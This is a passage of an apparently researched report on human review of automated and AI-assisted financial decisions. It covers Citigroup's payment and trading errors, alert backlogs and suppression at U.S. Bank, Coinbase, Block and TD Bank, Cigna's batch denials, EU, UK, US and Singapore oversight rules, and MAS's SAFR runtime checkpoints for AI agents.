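Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back, but some lenders kept about $500 million. The trial court ruled in their favour, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), one reason was that the lenders should have recognised a mistake, since many people thought Revlon was insolvent and its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. The same information might have alerted the approvers if their screen had described the entry as early repayment in full. Citibank had settled with all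 ten remaining lenders by December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Recovery took more than two years. Dickinson Law counts five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A list of 711 warnings

Citigroup's London securities firm made a different kind of mistake on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. Two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) give enough detail to reconstruct what the trader saw.

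A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size, but in a field that depended on a price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected that number and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

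A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft warnings. The most useful warning, about the size of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. Reading the full list would have meant going through 40 screens, which takes about 24 minutes at two seconds a line. The trader could cancel the basket or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them.

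A better list might not have been enough, because the trader clicked OK on the next box, which was short and correct. It showed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The notices don't explain why the trader clicked OK. The trader may have misread the number or clicked without looking, and a firm would need a different remedy for each.

Most of the basket never reached the market:

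| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders stopped it | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| It was still available for sale when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| The firm sold it | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the total, though some of that was luck, because a market happened to be closed when the typing error was made. The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a European share index within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

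### The people watching for alerts

Two monitoring teams could have intervened. The team that normally watched such orders was on planned leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order. The team had also been short of staff, with one job vacant for a year. Within six seconds, the trading system sent the covering desk 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The monitoring screen showed that all 284 orders came from the same trader, but nobody escalated the alerts. As markets fell, the covering desk answered clients' questions and searched the news for a cause, without realising that one of Citigroup's own orders was responsible.

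The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed about the remaining eight at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The risk system showed a position of minus $800 million, and growing rapidly, when it should have shown plus $1.075 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

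The FCA points out that a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and by the time of the incident it was $4 billion. London introduced the same limit eleven days after the incident. But a $4 billion limit would not stop a mistaken order for $3.9 billion, which would still be 67 times what the trader intended. For mistaken orders between the soft limit of $100 million and the hard limit, the firm still depends on someone reading a warning.

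There had been signs that traders didn't read the pop-up warnings. In November 2020, another trader closed the same kind of pop-up and missed a real problem, then explained that traders saw it often. Internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored overrides of the soft limits, and compliance staff found a similar gap in October. The Prudential Regulation Authority doesn't report how often traders overrode the warnings or how often they were right to, so it's unclear from the notices whether this trader was unusually careless.

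The order of alerts had also caused a loss before. In May 2018, the firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price for a client, and the exchange rejected both orders as too large. The firm's monitoring system neither linked the two rejections nor ranked alerts by size, and staff dealt with the alerts one after another. They saw the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but the alert for the rejected sale was so far down the queue that they found it only after the auction had closed. The firm had bought two million shares without selling any, which cost it $2.7 million.

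### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported the following February. According to the Irish Times reprint, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a sanctions check had stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system. Technology staff told an employee to enter them on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee was supposed to delete the zeros but didn't.

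A second employee checked the entry and missed the error too. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared. The bank reversed the credit several hours later. Citigroup did not confirm the amount, but said that its controls had promptly found the error and would have stopped any money from leaving. The entry screen evidently lacked a rule rejecting any credit larger than the bank's total assets, a check that needs no reviewer.

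The Financial Times also obtained a count of errors that the bank caught in time. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* reports 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. Such a count partly makes up for the lack of published successes, but it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The fall from 13 to 10 could be due to fewer mistakes, worse detection or chance.

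A firm can estimate the errors nobody noticed if two checks examine the same cases independently. If the first finds a errors, the second finds b, and m of these are the same, the total is roughly

a × b / m

Suppose the first check finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first also found. The second check found 24 of the first check's 40, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all errors, the total is 50 (30 divided by 0.6). The two checks together found 46, so four are still missing. The method fails in a case like Revlon, where the reviewers shared the same misunderstanding, because their results would overlap too much and the estimated total would be too low.

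### U.S. Bank's limit on alerts

Unlike the Citigroup mistakes, which all reached someone who could have stopped them, many suspicious transactions at U.S. Bank never reached an investigator. From 2009 to 2014, the bank limited money-laundering alerts to the number its staff could handle, according to the statement of facts that US prosecutors published in 2018.

The bank's own staff showed what this cost by testing below the threshold. The test works like this:

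1. Take transactions that scored just too low to raise an alert.
2. Have investigators review a random sample of them as if they were alerts.
3. Work out what share of the sample deserves a report to the authorities.
4. Multiply that share by the number of transactions in the band.

If 2,000 transactions lie in the band below the threshold and 30 of a sample of 100 deserve a report, the bank is missing about 600, with a 95% range of roughly 420 to 780. It should then lower the threshold and test the next band, and continue until the share of transactions that deserve a report is small enough to justify stopping.

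U.S. Bank found that between 30% and 80% of the transactions in its tests led to a report. At the large US banks surveyed in 2017, only about 4% of ordinary alerts did. The transactions that U.S. Bank ignored were apparently much better leads than the typical alert elsewhere. The bank stopped the tests in 2012 instead of hiring people and lowering the threshold.

After finally removing the limits, the bank reviewed earlier transactions. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports, or about nine reports for every 100 alerts. That rate is far below the test results but twice the 2017 average. It is probably a better guide than the test results to what the limits missed overall, because the tests covered only selected transactions.

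The limit resembles the moving threshold described earlier, but U.S. Bank had no floor based on risk. Once the tests ended, the bank no longer knew what it was missing. Prosecutors found that bank employees had hidden the limits from the regulator. The penalties totaled about $613 million. In 2020 FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000, saying staff had warned him about the limits.

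### Backlogs at Coinbase and Block

New York's financial regulator reported in January 2023 that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had more than 100,000 unreviewed transaction-monitoring alerts by late 2021. It fined Coinbase $50 million and required the company to spend another $50 million on compliance. Coinbase had hired contractors to clear the backlog, but the regulator criticised the quality of their work and the company's supervision of them.

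The same regulator fined the payment company Block $40 million in April 2025. The backlog at its Cash App service had grown from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020. If this took about two years, alerts exceeded reviews by roughly 300 per working day. At the 47 minutes per alert estimated earlier for large banks, reviewing the excess would have required about 35 more full-time employees. This estimate is rough, because Block's alerts may have taken much less time than a bank's, but it suggests that even a small permanent staff shortage can produce a backlog of more than 100,000 alerts.

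A backlog and a limit on alerts can have similar results for customers and the police, since nobody examines the transaction in time. Block's managers could see the size of the problem from the queue, but U.S. Bank's queue looked manageable, and only the tests below the alert threshold revealed the staff shortage. A regulator who compares firms by the size of their backlogs could therefore mistake a bank that suppresses alerts for one with enough staff.

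In November 2025, Ireland's central bank fined Coinbase's European company about €21.5 million. Errors in the setup of its monitoring software had left more than 30 million transactions only partly checked. When the company screened them again, it filed 2,708 reports, or about one for every 11,000 transactions. A random sample of 3,000 would most likely have contained no transaction that led to a report. Because random samples can miss such rare cases, tests below a threshold concentrate on transactions that scored just under it. Such tests would not find a fault that removes transactions from scoring altogether. To find one, a firm has to compare the number of transactions it processed with the number its software checked.

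### What TD Bank's employees noticed

When TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, US prosecutors said that it had left $18.3 trillion of transactions, about 92% of its volume, out of its automated monitoring over more than six years. They linked this to a policy of keeping budgets flat from year to year. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion.

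Employees noticed the suspicious activity anyway. One customer brought large amounts of cash to branches and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. According to prosecutors, a branch employee asked how this could not be money laundering, and a back-office colleague replied that it certainly was. One branch manager told another that they needed to shut it down.

These employees saw enough to recognise the problem, so a clearer screen would have added little. They lacked a reliable way to get the accounts closed once they were suspicious, and the gift cards gave some of them a reason not to look for one. Prosecutors naturally chose the most striking messages, and employees at other branches may have reported similar customers successfully. Even so, the messages show that a bank can fail after an employee has made the right judgement.

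### Claims denied in batches at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to review certain claims by comparing each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the two didn't match Cigna's list, the system prepared a denial for one of the company's doctors to sign. Internal records reportedly showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said doctors could sign 50 denials at once without opening the patients' files.

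Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would have taken 5,000 hours at one minute each. The reporters also found that a single doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in a month. If she worked 160 hours that month and had no other duties, she had at most 9.6 seconds for each claim. Any firm can calculate this upper limit from the number of decisions and the hours worked, without knowing which decisions were right. It can use the limit to check whether reviewers had enough time to read the cases, but not whether they read them.

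Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx simply matched codes, did not use AI, and helped to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that no patient went without care because of the review, since it took place after treatment. Patients could still have to pay for that treatment if the claim was denied. But a claim that fails a sound rule may deserve denial even if nobody opens the file, and speed alone does not prove that a decision was wrong.

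Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised that a doctor would decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. If they are true, Cigna's system acted autonomously while its records showed *act with approval*.

### Display, workload, incentives or authority

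Most of these cases had several causes. For each, the table lists the cause that seems to have mattered most and what revealed or stopped the failure.

| Case | What reviewers had in front of them | Main cause | What revealed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment | An incomplete entry and a warning without an amount | Display, and a shared misunderstanding | Discovery the next day |
| Share basket | 711 warnings, then a correct total | Display, and no hard limit on the basket | Automatic blocks, then the trader's look at the risk system |
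| $81 trillion credit | A little-used screen with zeros already filled in | Display | A check of account balances |
| U.S. Bank | Nothing, for transactions above the limit on alerts | Incentives to save on staff | Tests below the threshold |
| Coinbase and Block | More alerts than staff could review | Workload | The size of the backlog |
| TD Bank | Large cash deposits at the counter | Budgets, and no effective authority | Criminal investigation |
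| Cigna, as reported | A batch of prepared denials | Incentives and workload | Journalists with internal records |

Showing the total about to leave the bank would probably have stopped the Revlon payment. It would probably have been less effective for the share basket, because the trader had already accepted a correct total. More people on the monitoring desk might have ended the sale a few minutes sooner, but only a limit that the trader couldn't override would reliably have prevented it.

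At U.S. Bank, a new screen would have made no difference, and more investigators would have helped only if managers had then allowed more alerts. At TD Bank, someone with the power to close accounts needed to hear from the branches and act. Whether a change to the review process would have helped at Cigna depends on disputed facts. If the doctors lacked time, smaller batches would have helped. If the company wanted signatures rather than reviews, the doctors would have had little reason to open the files even with an hour for each claim.

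In the two Citigroup cases where employees caught the error within hours, they found it by seeing the effect of the entry rather than by rereading the instruction. The trader was looking at the firm's total exposure and the third employee at account balances, both calculated separately from the screen on which someone had typed the entry. The second employee in the $81 trillion case checked the transaction itself and missed the error, as the second and third approvers of the Revlon payment had done.

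## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Cigna's records reportedly showed a doctor's signature on every denial, and patients sued over whether a doctor had really made the decision. The same issue arises under any law on automated decisions that treats a case differently because a person took part in it. A firm has to work out what knowledge, powers and time each law requires a reviewer to have for the review to count. Legislators have written a fair amount about knowledge and powers but very little about time.

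### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software alone. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

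A firm may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The customer can request this human review after an automated decision, whereas a review before the decision can take the case outside Article 22.

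The article doesn't specify how much the person in the first kind of review has to do. Europe's data-protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making that the person's involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's output, without any real influence on the result, doesn't count as human involvement.

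The guidelines set no minimum review time, but a reviewer needs enough time to consider all the relevant data. At the Chinese bank where loan officers worked faster or slower depending on their workload, and where the GDPR played no part, a file had 20 to 30 pages, not counting supporting documents. At a minute a page, an officer would need about 25 minutes per file and could finish 17 in a seven-hour day. The median officer decided 19 a day. Experienced officers can probably skip some pages safely, so this doesn't show that their reviews were inadequate. A European lender could use the same calculation to justify its caseload to a regulator.

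### When the credit score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice closed an obvious loophole in Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to pay what they owe and passes the scores to banks. A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only helped prepare the decision, which the bank made.

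Article 22 applies only if there is a decision about a person, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects that person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The difficult question was whether a score is a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes a passage explaining why the Court considered more than the bank's formal role. If only the bank's act were a decision, firms could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The applicant could not get an explanation from the scoring agency, and the bank could not give one because it had never seen the calculation.

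The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) points out that this prohibition applies even if the individual never invokes it.

Thus, even when a bank's loan officers look at every application, the agency's software can still be making the decision in law. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. Officers who refuse nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score blindly, or they may be reading the files and reaching the same conclusion.

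The bank could measure how much the score influences its officers by hiding it from them for a random tenth of applicants. An override rate can't measure this. Suppose that officers refuse 97% of 900 low-scoring applicants when they see the score, and 75% of another 100 when they don't. Seeing the score then raises the refusal rate by 22 percentage points, give or take about 9. If they refused 97% of both groups, the score would add little to what they found in the file. The Court didn't propose such a test, and a judge might not accept it.

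### Explaining the decision to the customer

A second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. The judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), holds that giving the customer a complex formula isn't enough, but that explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the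 firm's interests against the customer's.

In a simplified example, a lender's score starts at 500, rises by 2 points for every €1,000 of annual income and falls by 40 for every missed payment. The lender approves applications that score at least 560. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and one missed payment scores 540. The lender could explain that the application would have succeeded without the missed payment, or with an income of €50,000. If the missed payment was recorded in error, the applicant would then know to dispute it.

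The reviewer who handles the dispute needs to know where the record of the missed payment came from and have the power to correct it and rerun the score. The lender also has to keep the version of the model it used, because an updated version may not explain the earlier refusal, as Han found.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 22 concerns a decision about one person. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, concerns the system: the company that supplies a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

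- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it.

Under Article 26, a bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

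The duty concerning automation bias conflicts most with the research, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent this bias. A supplier could put a warning in the manual and claim to have met this part of the Act, but results from seeded test cases would be much better evidence.

The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. A loan officer checking the credit score on an application would therefore work under Article 14, while a colleague checking the same application for a forged payslip might not. The exemption is hard to justify on the basis of harm to customers, because a wrongly frozen account can do more damage than a refused loan. Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect the customer if the effect is serious enough.

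The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Until then, European lenders have no duty under Article 14, but the GDPR and the two judgments already apply.

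### The United Kingdom's new test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

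Inside Privacy quotes the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as saying that the law has gone from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Firms must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

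The regulator, the ICO, published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin, the rules apply under this guidance when a system makes a significant decision about a person and no human was meaningfully involved. Chambers, writing about recruitment, says a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. By this standard, reviewing a card payment after it has gone through doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

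A reviewer's authority alone may not be enough. The ICO warned in earlier guidance on AI that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have really assessed its output. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The new law gives firms less reason to pretend that a person makes the decision. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a month. Reviewing each for five minutes takes 833 hours. If the software refuses them without review and 3% of applicants contest the result, the lender can spend 30 minutes on each of those 300 cases and use only 150 hours. The applicant may also supply a fact the software lacked, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone with the same name. A reviewer who sees only the original file can't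 discover that.

However, the other 9,700 applicants get no review, and people who don't understand a refusal or need money immediately may not contest it. The lender could spend another 100 hours checking 200 of these cases at random. It would find wrong incomes, outdated debts and mistaken identities, but it still wouldn't learn which applicants would have repaid.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

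US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

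The official commentary on Regulation B covers the review band, which it calls a "gray band". If the software refuses the application because of the score, the stated reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the score falls in the band and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. The officer's reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed, so an officer who refuses without reading the file cannot truthfully give any.

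A screen that fills in the reasons automatically can cause a false notice even when the refusal is justified. An officer might refuse because of an unexplained gap in employment while the software lists high credit-card debt as the reason. The lender should ask for the officer's reasons before displaying the software's. The software's reasons may also depend on the method used to extract them, as they did in the first fraud experiment. The commentary accepts any sound method, so two lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different reasons.

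### The 2026 revision of US bank guidance

Bank supervisors called for "effective challenge" in the 2011 version of their separate guidance on models. They defined this as critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed, and said it depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence. They wrote the guidance for employees who test models rather than those who decide individual cases, but the TD Bank and U.S. Bank cases suggest that the same conditions matter for both.

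On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies to every institution the FDIC supervises. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents withdrawn the same day, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The duty to monitor for money laundering, which led to the penalties in the previous section, remains because it comes from statute.

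The revised model risk management guidance gives examiners little to enforce. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. If a bank uses an ordinary statistical model to score a payment and a language model to summarise it for the reviewer, the guidance covers only the scoring model.

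### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that firms should meet the sections on governance and risk assessment from 7 October 2027, and those on controls and staff by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives the same dates, while The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) gives the second date as 8 October 2028. MAS guidelines aren't binding law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing the firm's risk.

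The Straits Times reports that credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls, and that firms will need "strict human control" and enough skilled staff. The November 2025 draft covered reviewers' working conditions in more detail than most rules do. Mondaq's summary says that oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue and include documented interventions. Baker McKenzie adds that firms would regularly review whether relevant staff had adequate capability and capacity. A bank that follows this advice has to compare its caseload with its staffing, but it can choose its own standard. MAS plans to consult on further guidance for AI agents in 2027.

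### No minimum time and no required catch rate

| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | All the relevant data | Change the decision | No minimum |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits and what its output means | Override the output or stop the system | "Necessary support", without a figure |
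| UK Act, with the draft guidance | Enough for meaningful involvement | Change the outcome | Before the decision takes effect; no minimum |
| US Regulation B | The factors behind the refusal | Give specific reasons | 30 days for the notice; no minimum for the review |
| Singapore's guidelines | Depends on the risk | Keep control of the system | Adequate staff, without a figure |

Legislators could require each firm to set a maximum caseload for its reviewers and show how it arrived at the figure. Without such a duty, a firm can give its reviewers full authority and good training, then send them so many cases that they have no time to use either. A single review time set by law would make little sense for both a $20 card payment and a mortgage.

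None of these rules sets the share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and suppliers to state that level in the instructions, but the figure covers only the software. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who saw the software's prediction did worse than the software alone, so the supplier's figure may not describe the decisions that customers receive.

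### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who co-authored that experiment, made the best-known case against these duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

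Green wrote about governments, but a bank can use a reviewer in the same way. An invented example shows how a review could satisfy most of the requirements in the table and still increase errors. Let e be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and h the share of right recommendations that they wrongly override. If all errors cost the same, review reduces errors only when

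e × c > (1 − e) × h

Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers correct 30% of its mistakes but override 2% of its correct recommendations. They remove 1.5 errors per 100 cases and add 1.9, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.4%. They would have to correct more than 38% of the mistakes to lower the error rate.

The usual reply is that firms should measure whether oversight works. A firm can estimate c and h by planting cases with wrong and right recommendations among reviewers' normal workload. If reviewers correct 50 of 100 planted mistakes and wrongly override 20 of 1,000 good recommendations, the best estimates (c = 50%, h = 2%) pass the test comfortably. But h could plausibly be as high as 3.1%, in which case reviewers would have to correct 59% of the mistakes to pass. The firm would need more than these 1,100 cases before it could claim that its reviewers help.

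Measurement can also protect reviewers from unfair blame, provided the firm records their working conditions along with their errors. A log that records who approved a bad payment, but not that the person had 200 cases that day, is evidence only against the employee. Regulators can also penalize executives, as FinCEN did when it fined a former U.S. Bank executive.

This reply answers Green's objection only if a bad result has consequences. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The agency would then have to submit both justifications to public review. A bank couldn't publish all its fraud controls without helping fraudsters, but it could give the test results to its regulator. The rules in the table don't expressly require a firm to test its reviewers this way, or to stop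 using the software if the reviewers fail.

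## Review of payments and other actions proposed by AI agents

Unlike a clerk who enters supplier payments during the day, an AI agent can propose them all night. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* warns that an agent could make thousands of transactions overnight. If a hypothetical company's agent proposed 10,000 payments a day, about seven a minute, and reviewers spent two minutes on each, the company would need 48 reviewers, some on night shifts.

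An agent's authority can also lapse between approval and execution. If a company approves about 415 payments an hour and they wait two hours on average before they go out, about 830 are waiting at any moment. If the company then withdraws the agent's mandate, reviewers will have approved all 830 without knowing about the withdrawal. A clerk sending the payments would probably hear about it and stop, but software will keep sending them unless someone has given it a rule to stop when a mandate is withdrawn.

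### How far firms let AI decide alone

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI, but full autonomy in only 2%. *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that the FCA's chief executive said in June 2026 that more than 80% of UK financial firms were using or adopting AI. That figure includes firms that use AI for any purpose, so it doesn't show how much authority they have given it.

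Counting uses of AI can also make autonomy look rarer than it is. Suppose a bank has 50 uses of AI. One approves a million card payments a day by itself, and the other 49 together help employees with 20,000 decisions a day. AI then makes about 98% of these decisions by itself, even though only 2% of the uses are autonomous.

The survey also predates some of the systems built to let agents pay. *Trust Boundary of SaaS Will Include Customers' AI Agents* dates the announcements of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay to 2025. Banks remain wary of their customers' agents. The Business Times reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted these agents' access to accounts, and that the head of MAS, Singapore's central bank, urged people not to give agents their account details.

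### Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime

On 3 July 2026 MAS published an industry paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). MAS worked on it with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. The paper proposes a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution.

SAFR is not regulatory guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR also doesn't set supervisory expectations or anticipate what future guidance will require. A bank can therefore ignore it without breaking a rule. But MAS told Singapore's parliament in August that its broader guidelines on AI risk, covered in the previous section, apply to agents.

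Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that share one structured record, the "governance envelope", which contains the agent's intended action, reasons and evidence.

1. **Agent identity.** The system checks the agent against a register before it considers anything else.
2. **Controls repository.** This is the institution's rulebook. It holds internal policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and the mandates that users have given.
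3. **Disposition engine.** This compares the proposed action with the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
4. **Audit log.** This records every such decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The four outcomes might look like this for an agent that pays a company's suppliers. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | Example | What happens to the payment | When a person sees it |
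|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | $300 to a regular supplier | It goes out | Perhaps never |
| Proceed with a flag | $300 to the same supplier, for the third time this week | It goes out | Afterwards |
| Refer | $8,000, above the agent's limit | It waits | Before it goes out |
| Reject | $300 to a supplier outside the mandate | It doesn't go out | Perhaps never |

Letting a flagged action proceed makes sense when somebody can undo it. On an instant-payment system such as Pix, a reviewer who opens the flagged payment an hour later can only try to recover the money. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists reversibility among the factors that organisations in any industry should consider before deploying an agent, along with the range of actions it can take and its level of autonomy.

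Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. The agent can produce the governance record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway is probably easier to add to an agent that a bank has bought from a vendor. However, an ordinary request to pay $300 doesn't include the reasons for the payment, so the reviewer of a referred case may have less evidence.

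Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that the companies have applied SAFR to three kinds of work. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments, which is meant to make compliance review faster and more consistent. In client engagement, they draft material for employees to use with clients. Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore supplied the examples. The law firms and Fintech News Singapore report no error rates or referral numbers for these examples, which are therefore evidence that companies can fit the framework to their work but provide little evidence that it stops bad payments.

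These accounts also explain when an action goes to a person, but not how many actions a person can review. A bank has to settle that number along with the rules in the repository. The disposition engine would work equally well whether a rule referred 1% or 10% of the invented company's 10,000 payments. At two minutes a case, however, 1% would take one reviewer about half a day, and 10% would take five reviewers all day.

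*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) raises the separate concern that outsiders can't inspect the limits a bank enforces this way. It proposes that the bank also issue a statement of what its agent may do and how well the bank has tested those limits. A supplier or business partner could then examine the statement before relying on the agent.

### Mandates and payment protocols

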